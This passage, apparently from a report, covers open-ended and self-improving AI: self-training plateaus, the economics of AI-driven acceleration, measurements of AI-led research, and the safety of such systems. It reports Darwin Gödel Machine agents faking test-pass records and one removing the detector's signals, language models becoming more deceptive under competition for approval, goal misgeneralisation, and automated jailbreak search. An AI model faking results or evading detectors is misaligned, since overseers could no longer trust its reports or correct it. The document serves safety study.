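Researchers have since applied these methods to other kinds of task. Zheng and colleagues cite two successors from 2026, MM-Zero for models that handle images and G-Zero for open-ended writing. Answers in both areas are harder to check than a program's output. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of DeepMind in August 2026, said that Gemini generates some of its own training data and looks for strategies absent from human data, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). DeepMind has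 not published a test showing how many of these strategies are new.

### New companies

Several leading researchers have left to pursue these ideas at their own companies. Tim Rocktäschel, who led DeepMind's open-endedness team, and Clune, who worked on POET, Genie and SIMA 2, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence".

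David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence. In *The Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton had argued that AI was approaching the limits of what it could learn from human data. They expected future agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world.

### The 2024 forecast about passive data

Hughes and colleagues had similarly predicted in 2024 that scaling on passively collected data would soon stop producing gains. The large improvements in AI systems since then do not refute the forecast, because developers also changed their methods, training larger models and adding far more reinforcement learning.

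There is good evidence that the added learning mattered. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The underlying model had not grown, so passive data cannot explain the difference. The SIMA 2 results also fit the forecast, since Gemini could hardly play 3D games before it trained on them.

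But passive data still mattered. Absolute Zero and AlphaEvolve both worked better with larger models, which suggests that a model learns or searches more effectively on its own if it already knows more. Google has also continued to invest in pretraining. Playtech reports that Logan Kilpatrick of DeepMind called Gemini 4 the company's largest and most ambitious pretraining run so far. Google evidently still expected some return from pretraining, though the size of the investment does not prove that the returns were good. Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini still needs human data to remain useful and to understand how people want to work.

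GoogleWatchBlog reports that Gemini models also test hypotheses and train experimental models by themselves, and that AI agents control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini. No automatic process yet produces the next version of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu attributes some of DeepMind's recent progress to recursive self-improvement but did not say how much, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

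The forecast was right that learning from active experience would become a major source of progress. Its claim that scaling on passive data would soon plateau remains unproven. To test it, a developer would have to publish results for models of increasing size trained only on passive data. Most published gains come from finished systems, which are also trained with reinforcement learning.

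## Whether self-generated improvement has limits

SIMA 2, AlphaEvolve and Absolute Zero all improved on what they started with, but their results don't show how far such improvement can go. People who call self-generated improvement "unbounded" may be making any of three claims:

- New challenges never run out.
- Capability never stops rising.
- Capability rises at an increasing rate.

A system can satisfy one of these without the others. XLand's generator could supply more new tasks than anyone could train an agent on, but an agent that has mastered its physics and goal language learns little from more tasks of the same kind. Capability can also rise forever by ever smaller amounts. A learner that halves its errors in every round scores 50 per cent, then 75, then 87.5, and never reaches 100. The 2024 definition of open-endedness mainly concerns the supply of challenges, and a random walk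 meets it without having any capability.

### Where improvement can stop

A player soon runs out of things to learn in a small game. Tic-tac-toe, one of the games in SPIRAL, has fewer than 20,000 possible board arrangements, and a player who never loses has mastered it. Go is also finite, but it is so large that this limit hardly matters in practice.

The learner can also reach its own limit, because a network of fixed size can hold only so many skills. Hughes and colleagues gave this as one reason AdA's novelty would level off after about a month.

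Finally, training on the feedback may stop making the system better. The result of a Go game is always correct, but KataGo could not learn from it how to handle ring attacks that no training opponent tried. Outside games, even the score may be wrong. If a language model grades essays and gives long ones higher marks, a model trained on those marks will keep improving its score after its essays have stopped getting better.

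### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asked how far an AI system could improve with no new information from outside. Tom Schaul works at DeepMind and also co-wrote its 2024 paper on open-endedness. In his closed system, an outside observer judges the agent's performance, but the agent never learns the verdict. It has to learn from a substitute inside the system, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that such an agent can master any capability if three conditions hold:

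- Feedback: the substitute gives enough information to learn from, and continues to agree with what the observer wants.
- Coverage: the agent's self-generated data stay broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- Scale: the agent has enough capacity, memory and computing power.

Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats scale as a temporary problem and concentrates on feedback and coverage.

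His example is a system that does mathematics. The agent writes proofs, a program checks them, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement on a list. It can also state and prove smaller results and store them for later use. The agent might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, even though the system had received no outside input since the start.

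Mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem because a program can check a proof. Schaul is mainly interested in "Socratic learning", in which the agent's inputs and outputs are language of any kind, and he finds no existing source of feedback sufficient for it. Predicting the next word of a text is only loosely related to being useful, and gives no guidance beyond the text. Human ratings express what people want, but a system that asks people is no longer closed. A model that imitates those ratings can work inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and reinforcement learning can correct only the agent's behaviour, not the feedback.

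Schaul proposes that the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with rules and a score that a programmer can write down. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for language as a whole, and a large variety of games improves coverage. A further critic would drop games that proved harmful, and the agent might write new ones itself. But the choice of games then needs feedback too, just as the manifesto's watchman needed someone to watch him, and Schaul leaves open whether a measure such as learning progress would be good enough.

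The three conditions are so demanding that a system meeting them would succeed almost automatically. It is harder to know whether a real system can keep meeting them. A closed system can also only work out the consequences of what it already contains. It could prove a theorem, for example, but would need data from patients or experiments to discover an unknown side effect of a drug.

### Plateaus and declines in self-training

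Several experiments with language models have reached these limits within a few rounds. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas, partly on its own earlier attempts. On one test, its accuracy rose from 63.4 to 69.1 per cent over four rounds, then levelled off at 68.9 and 69.2 per cent in the next two. According to the researchers, the model's own formulas had become about as good as it could make them, so training on them further could improve it little.

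In another experiment, performance eventually fell. R-Zero, a method from 2025, has a questioner that writes mathematics problems and a solver that answers each one several times. There is no answer key, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the questioner's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|.

In R-Zero, the questioner gets a reward of 1 if five out of ten answers agree and 0.2 if nine agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. The model's accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

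Majority voting is a weak form of feedback. If the solver makes the same mistake in six of ten attempts, the vote marks that mistake as correct and training reinforces it. Absolute Zero avoids this by running the program to get the answer.

Wang and colleagues emphasise another cause, a lack of new information. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's problems and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's were for it to predict. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero, so the new material resembled the old and the solver was mostly practising what it could already do. They report the same pattern for five other methods, and recommend stopping when the difference stays low for two rounds.

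*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a failure of coverage that it calls the "Diversity Illusion". Questions may differ within one batch but return in later rounds, much as old strategies return in rock-paper-scissors. They may also differ only on the surface. For example, a question about dividing 12 apples among three children and one about dividing 12 coins among three pirates train the same skill.

Better selection can delay the decline. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations. They measured compositionality, or how regularly a phrase's meaning follows from its parts. Without filtering, compositionality rose and then fell. Selecting outputs by how well they served a task maintained it, but selecting them at random did not.

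These experiments used small models and fixed methods, so they don't prove that every form of self-training must eventually stop improving a model. ProRL's longer training on more varied problems had produced solutions that its original model never found. But the experiments show that a model can keep generating tasks long after it has stopped learning from them.

### A simple equation for acceleration

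For capability to accelerate, each improvement has to make further improvements easier. A simple equation describes this feedback:

dA/dt = A^r.

A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(r−1). As A increases, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1. The table starts from A = 1 at time 0.

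| r | Formula for A | Time 1 | Time 1.5 | Time 1.9 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 16 | 400 | No finite value |

With r = 0.5, capability grows without limit, and it gains more in the second unit of time (1.75) than in the first (1.25). But the proportional gain falls from 125 to 78 per cent, and economists who ask whether AI progress will accelerate usually mean the proportional rate.

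The equation is only a guide. With r = 1.5, it predicts infinite capability at time 2, which is impossible, so it must fail before then. It also assumes that r is constant, although easy discoveries may run out or a new method may make more of them possible. The value of r depends on the scale used to measure A. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and tests of AI capability have no natural unit that would settle which to use. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also argues that a single equation is too simple, because progress in AI depends on investment in chips as well.

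### AI-assisted research as a feedback loop

Most of the evidence on acceleration concerns AI-assisted research, which works differently from competition between agents. In a league, agents are challenged by their opponents and get feedback from the results of games. When a language model helps to build its successor, people set the main goals, the model writes code and runs experiments, and tests show whether the new version is better. Fast progress in AI-assisted research is therefore not evidence that autocurricula can produce improvement without limit, though both need reliable feedback.

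Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when such a loop would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that the proportional growth rate keeps rising even if the number of researchers and computing power stay fixed. Their version of r combines all the ways better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones, and it can change over time.

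One reason it might fall is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 1 unit of computing power. If AI cuts one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 2 to 1.1. Cutting it to a hundredth still leaves a total of 1.01, so efficiency can't double until someone improves the other process. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider temporary "growth spurts" likely.

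They also made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In their data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, so they assumed that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For one extra point to lead to another, it must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

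To see how close AI companies are to this threshold, the researchers used an estimate by staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another, so the loop speeds up progress but cannot sustain an acceleration by itself.

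The 9 per cent is an average, and the benefit per point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true average further below the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

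### Measurements at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research AI carries out. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, meaning that it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. No category of work was fully autonomous. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models investigated and rated them. The figures are therefore self-reported and depend on Claude models' ratings of Claude's own work.

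The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven improvement in AI capabilities. The company crosses it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic still said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

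A few days later, METR reported on an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none to faster growth in training compute.

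This is better evidence than a company's own claim, but it has serious weaknesses. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such doubts, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

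Anthropic's staff also told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If the newer model is less than five index points ahead, this doubling would exceed 15 per cent per point. But the productivity figures come from informal polls, and research depends on more than staff time. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and wording, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

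On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

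Even a confirmed doubling would not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because growth could settle at the new rate, as it would if r equalled 1 and each improvement came twice as fast. Anthropic was also adding computing power throughout, whereas the economists' test holds it fixed. Acceleration can also have causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

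The simplest extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration, but the public cannot check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

DeepMind has published less. Kavukcuoglu's claim about recursive self-improvement is his own judgement, and he gave no figures with it. He made the claim to the Financial Times in November, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time is far smaller than a doubling, but it measures a single improvement rather than the overall pace of research.

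## Safety of systems that set their own challenges

The safety debate about open-ended systems began with the problem that designers choose the conditions of the search but not its results. This problem exists however fast development goes, but if AI systems speed up their own development, people also have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Some researchers conclude that open-ended systems need strict limits, and others that defences will have to be open-ended too. The relevant experiments are small, and most use simulated mazes or small language models.

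### What the designer wants and what the agents pursue

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet and two of POET's developers, Clune and Lehman, asked whether anyone can control an open-ended search without losing its creativity. They distinguished between what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the search rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives).

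In ordinary machine learning, designers nearly always reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in an image classifier. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which pressures might eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating biological evolution as if its purpose had been to produce beneficial intelligence.

| Level | In evolution |
|---|---|
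| Ideal objective | Beneficial general intelligence (assumed for the comparison) |
| Explicit incentives | Survive and reproduce |
| Agent incentives | Hunger, sexual desire and other human drives |

Evolution produced human intelligence even though survival and reproduction do not require it. Human drives then stopped reliably promoting reproduction. People use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

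Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap was good for humanity, because people who only maximised their number of offspring would have no time for justice, art or friendship. Most safety research tries to prevent such gaps by tying an AI's goals closely to human ones, since a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips.

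The comparison with evolution should not reassure the designers of an open-ended AI, because they would be in evolution's position. Humans approve of their break with evolution because they judge it by their own values, and agents that outgrew their incentives might approve of the result just as much. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that safety may depend on whether such agents come to share human values or respect people. They suggest studying how human morality evolved and how easily evolution might have turned out differently.

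Past attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and cane toads did great damage in Australia without solving the problem they were released to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose several experiments and tools:

- Run a search for a while, then continue it in several copies with different random seeds. If the copies end up far apart, chance plays a large part in the outcome.
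- Train a controller that receives an exact description of a goal and sets the search's incentives to reach it.
- Give a search one list of wanted outcomes and one of unwanted outcomes, and test whether it can achieve the wanted ones without ever finding a good example of an unwanted one. In a simpler version, it looks for new robot behaviours without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.
- Move POET's walkers into a simulator with different physics, as a cheap substitute for testing them in the real world.
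- Let people guide the search, and use a model of their preferences where asking them would cost too much.
- Develop automatic ways to interpret agents, because a search may invent kinds of network that nobody has studied.

They did not carry out any of these experiments, and say that they offer "few confident recommendations".

### The safety chapter of the 2024 paper

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and they include a chapter on safety. They treat safety problems as part of open-endedness research, because people have little use for a system they cannot understand or direct. They organise the risks by how knowledge passes between people and AI.

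| Where the problem arises | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates something or acts | A discovery that also helps attackers | Safe exploration, penalties for side effects |
| People try to understand the results | Products too complex for informed oversight | Automated interpretability, systems designed to teach |
| People try to guide the search | A search that gets lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins | Human feedback, alerts about important surprises |
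| Society adapts | Feedback loops like those behind stock market "flash crashes" | Governance that can change quickly |
| People and AI systems interact | Two open-ended systems that bring each other's progress to a halt | Monitoring and rapid, coordinated responses |

Guiding an open-ended system is particularly difficult. A designer can redirect an ordinary reinforcement learning agent by changing its objective, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective and is unpredictable by design. Hughes and colleagues consider it an open problem to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

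They expect some failures to be unavoidable, so they want safety measures that become stronger with each failure. This could work for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because its developers can correct it the next day. It would not help with a failure so serious that nobody has a chance to learn from it.

### Do usefulness and oversight coincide?

The chapter's central argument follows from the definition of open-endedness. To oversee a system, people need to understand at least part of what it produces. If its products become too complex for them, the system may be unsafe, and it is no longer open-ended for human observers because they can't learn from it. Keeping a system open-ended for people therefore requires keeping it understandable, which oversight also requires.

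But a system that no longer meets the definition can keep running. AlphaZero kept getting stronger after average players could no longer learn from it. A company might also make money from medicines that no chemist understands, as long as they pass their trials. People who want knowledge from a system need to understand what it produces, which also helps them oversee it, but a system that makes a product or does a task can be useful without that oversight.

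Learnability also concerns prediction, not control. More data helps a weather forecaster predict a storm but not stop it. Hughes and colleagues' definition even requires that the observer not intervene in the system.

Learnability is a weak standard even for prediction, because it requires only that the observer's error shrink as more artifacts appear. If an overseer's error on a future artifact falls from 10 to 9, the system counts as learnable, even if a safety decision requires an error below 1. The error also covers only what the observer has chosen to predict. A chemist may get better at predicting how strongly a system's molecules bind to a target without noticing that the molecules are becoming more toxic.

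The novelty condition makes oversight harder. Sheth and colleagues point out that if a higher loss means that the observer gave an artifact a lower probability, novelty guarantees that an observer who stops learning will encounter artifacts it considers less and less probable. A safety test is in the same position, since it reflects what the testers knew when they wrote it. Some unpredictable artifacts are harmless, such as a surprising geometry proof, but the problem is more serious for a system that designs viruses or acts in the world.

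The argument is more convincing as a design requirement. Hughes and colleagues say that any open-ended system people want to build should help its observers keep understanding what it produces. This gives developers of scientific tools a practical reason to work on explanations, but they would still need separate controls.

### Safety tests that go out of date

Sheth and colleagues, at Microsoft and the German research centre CISPA, gave the most detailed account of these risks in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, first published in February 2025. They argue that engineers usually define a safety failure as a departure from a specification, but nobody can write a specification for a product that nobody has thought of yet. They therefore define safety as the continuing ability to identify, assess and reduce risks.

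On this view, the results of a safety test can go out of date. An ordinary model stays the same after testing, but an open-ended system acquires new skills and may acquire new goals. Testing each agent separately is also not enough. Agents with no wish to do harm may still end up in an equilibrium where each must harm others to get by. When something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to reproduce the steps that led to it, because those steps depended on chance and on an environment that has since changed.

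Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. They would give up speed and some novelty for safety in drug discovery, but accept more risk in games and art. They present the trade-off in a diagram without deriving it, but an example shows why it might arise. Suppose a system makes 1,000 products a day and reviewers can check only 100. The developers can slow the system to 100 a day, leave 900 products unchecked, or make the products so similar that one check covers ten. If a tool let the reviewers check 1,000 a day, the developers would not have to give up anything.

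Their remedies mostly try to make oversight grow with the system:

- Cheap monitors check every product and pass suspicious ones on to more expensive models or to people.
- An overseer learns alongside the system, so that it can judge new kinds of product.
- A separate open-ended system searches for harmful products in advance, and developers stop the main system if it comes too close to them.
- Limits on novelty or complexity keep each product within reach of what people can evaluate.
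- Fixed rules exclude some behaviour altogether, while the system explores freely elsewhere.

Each remedy has weaknesses. Limiting how far a product may differ from earlier ones does not limit how much products can change over many steps. In POET, small changes to flat ground led to very hard terrains. An overseer that learns alongside a system may come to share its blind spots, as both sides did when KataGo played itself. A search for harmful products may uncover information that somebody then has to keep secret, such as the recipe for a dangerous virus.

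Sheth and colleagues also discuss objections to their position. Heavy restrictions could slow research on systems that are still too weak to do much harm, so some people would wait until there is a concrete danger. Others think that open-ended systems cannot be controlled at all and that safety measures are therefore futile. Waiting makes more sense for a maze agent than for an agent with internet access.

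### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Two research groups, led by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah, demonstrated it in reinforcement learning agents in 2022. For example, a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until someone moves the cheese. The mouse then still navigates the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner.

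*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods that choose an agent's training environments could prevent goal misgeneralization. Michael Dennis, who had introduced regret-based environment design, was one of the researchers.

Ordinary training maximises the average score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that training stops within ε of the best possible average, and that the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in a share α of the training mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal scores well enough to be the result of training.

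For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still average a score of 0.99. Training that accepts anything above 0.98 may stop there. If the cheese is always elsewhere after training, the same mouse scores close to 0.

With minimax regret, the adversary can concentrate on mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and a policy that always goes to the corner has a regret of nearly 1 in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of mazes it is later given. The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see the whole maze.

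They tested the idea in three grid worlds, varying the share of revealing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly how many revealing mazes agents needed to learn the right goal under domain randomisation, which picks mazes at random.

| World | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Revealing mazes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
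| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect more keys than needed | 10% |

Methods that select mazes by regret usually did better. In the corner world, all of them taught the right goal when only 1 per cent of mazes were revealing, because they replayed those mazes far more often. The best combination was ACCEL, which edits existing mazes, and a program that solved each maze to calculate regret exactly. This combination worked in all three worlds even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was revealing.

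ACCEL did worse than random selection on the keys-and-chests task when it used a practical estimate of regret, the agent's best past score minus its current average. The revealing mazes in this task contain few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck. Its best past score therefore stayed low, and the estimate was small even though the true regret was large.

Learning potential, p(1 − p), might be a poor substitute for regret in correcting an agent's goals, even though Rutherford and colleagues found it better for building skills. An agent that never goes to the cheese has a success rate p of 0 in the mazes that reveal its mistake, so the measure would give those mazes no priority. This is an inference from the formula, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied that approach for goal misgeneralisation.

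Minimax regret also relies on a reward that is correct in rare cases. The adversary can put the cheese in an unusual place because the agent is still rewarded for finding it. If the reward is wrong in a situation the designers never considered, the method will train the agent thoroughly in the wrong behavior. Training must also include the revealing situations, either in the starting set or through edits. ACCEL succeeded with none in the starting set, but only when its edits could create them.

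### Competition that rewards deception

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to exploit their physics engine. Similarly, language models that compete for people's approval might learn to mislead if misleading messages win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this in simulated markets.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 real descriptions for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people, who each said what they thought of both messages and chose one.

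One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content and checked the accuracy of GPT-4o's results against human judgements.

Text feedback made the models more persuasive on average. On social media, the trained Qwen model won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind of problem before and after this training.

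| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

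Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five kinds of problem. The exceptions were for disinformation on social media, which fell for Llama under both training methods. The most striking figure in the paper's summary, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. Some of the summary's other pairs of gains and harms combine results from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained only on winning messages and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback.

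El and Zou interpret their results as a trade-off in which models succeed more by being less honest. Most of their data fit this interpretation, but Qwen's results on sales pitches don't. Training Qwen only on winning messages raised its win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent.

The gains in persuasiveness extended from simulated customers to real people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

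The audience judged only the messages, so an invented product feature could win votes without anyone checking it. An audience that could compare each pitch with the product description might have rewarded accuracy. The experiment also had only one round of selection and training. It shows that competition for approval can favour deception, but not whether deception would keep growing if rival models went on learning from one another, as agents do in a league.

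### Agents that falsify their test results

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, is an example of a self-improving system that cheated. Its developers reported that some agents made up records of passing software tests that they had never run. The agents then treated these records as evidence that their changes worked.

The developers tried to use the system to solve this problem by rewarding agents for fabricating less. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the signals the detector needed to recognise fabrication, so the fabrication continued undetected.

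This is a form of reward hacking. Ecoffet and colleagues had illustrated it with a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for collecting dirt and could puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt repeatedly. A coding agent that edits itself has more opportunities for reward hacking, because the code it may change can include the code that reports on its work. A safer design would keep the tests and the detector where the agent cannot edit them.

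The developers discovered the cheating, and the system's archive let people trace when a change had appeared. This partly addresses Sheth and colleagues' worry about traceability, at least for a system whose changes are readable code and whose archive is small enough for people to inspect.

### Open-ended search as a defence

Developers of language models use red teaming, in which testers write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People tend to repeat the kinds of attack they know, and automated methods can get stuck on one that works. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) therefore used open-ended search to find a wide variety of attacks. Two of the researchers, Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel, also wrote the 2024 paper on open-endedness.

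Rainbow Teaming keeps a grid of prompts, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it for another cell. The target model answers both the new prompt and the one already in that cell. A judge model then picks the more harmful answer, and the prompt that produced it stays in the cell. Like POET, the system preserves variety, since a prompt competes only with others in its own cell.

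More than 90 per cent of the resulting prompts succeeded against the tested models. The researchers then trained a small Llama 2 model to answer such prompts safely, and the success rate of new prompts of the same kind fell from about 92 per cent to below 1 per cent. A new search against the retrained model was much less successful but still found attacks, as with KataGo.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both attacker and defender. The model alternates between writing hostile prompts and answering them, while another model scores the results. The attacker's prompts were 21.8 per cent more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender did 65.5 per cent better on WildJailbreak, a collection of hostile prompts, than one trained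 against a fixed attacker.

They also proved that if this self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every hostile prompt. As with PAIRED, training is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. "Safe" also means safe according to the scoring model, so a harmful answer that this model misses would not count against the defender. A defender can also become safer by refusing harmless requests, though letting the model reason privately before writing its message reduced such refusals.

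These methods improve defences against the kinds of harm that their judges can detect. Rainbow Teaming finds new combinations of harm type and attack style, but people chose the types and styles in its grid, so the grid has no cell for a kind of attack they left out.

### Restriction or adaptive defence

There is a good case for restricting open-ended search until people can direct it reliably, which nobody has shown how to do. Most of the tests that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2020 would still be useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine cheated on a narrow measure that its developers watched closely. A system with more freedom would have more ways to cheat and be harder to watch. Sheth and colleagues want people to stay involved whenever open-ended AI runs, and they want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

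The opposing argument is that attackers will look for new weaknesses whether or not defenders do, and a fixed list of tests will miss some of them. Hughes and colleagues argue that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies have developed new institutions to govern increasingly capable people. Minimax regret provides small-scale evidence for this view, because an adversary that searched for mazes that exposed weaknesses corrected a mistake that random mazes left in place.

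The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the risk depends on what a search can affect. Rainbow Teaming produces text on a developer's computer, where people can read it before anyone acts on it. An agent that explores by sending messages, running experiments or changing its own safeguards can do damage before anyone reviews its actions. Sheth and colleagues partly accept this distinction, since they recommend simulations for risky work and open-ended systems as overseers. A reasonable policy would allow much more freedom to a search that only produces proposals than to one that can take actions. It would still have to protect the results, because a collection of successful attacks is useful to attackers.

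The harder disagreement is about whether defenders can find weaknesses fast enough. Repeated rounds of attack and defence made KataGo harder to beat but not secure. If language models behave similarly, adaptive defence will make attacks harder without making a system safe to run unsupervised. That may be enough for a chatbot, where an occasional failure does limited harm, but not for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.
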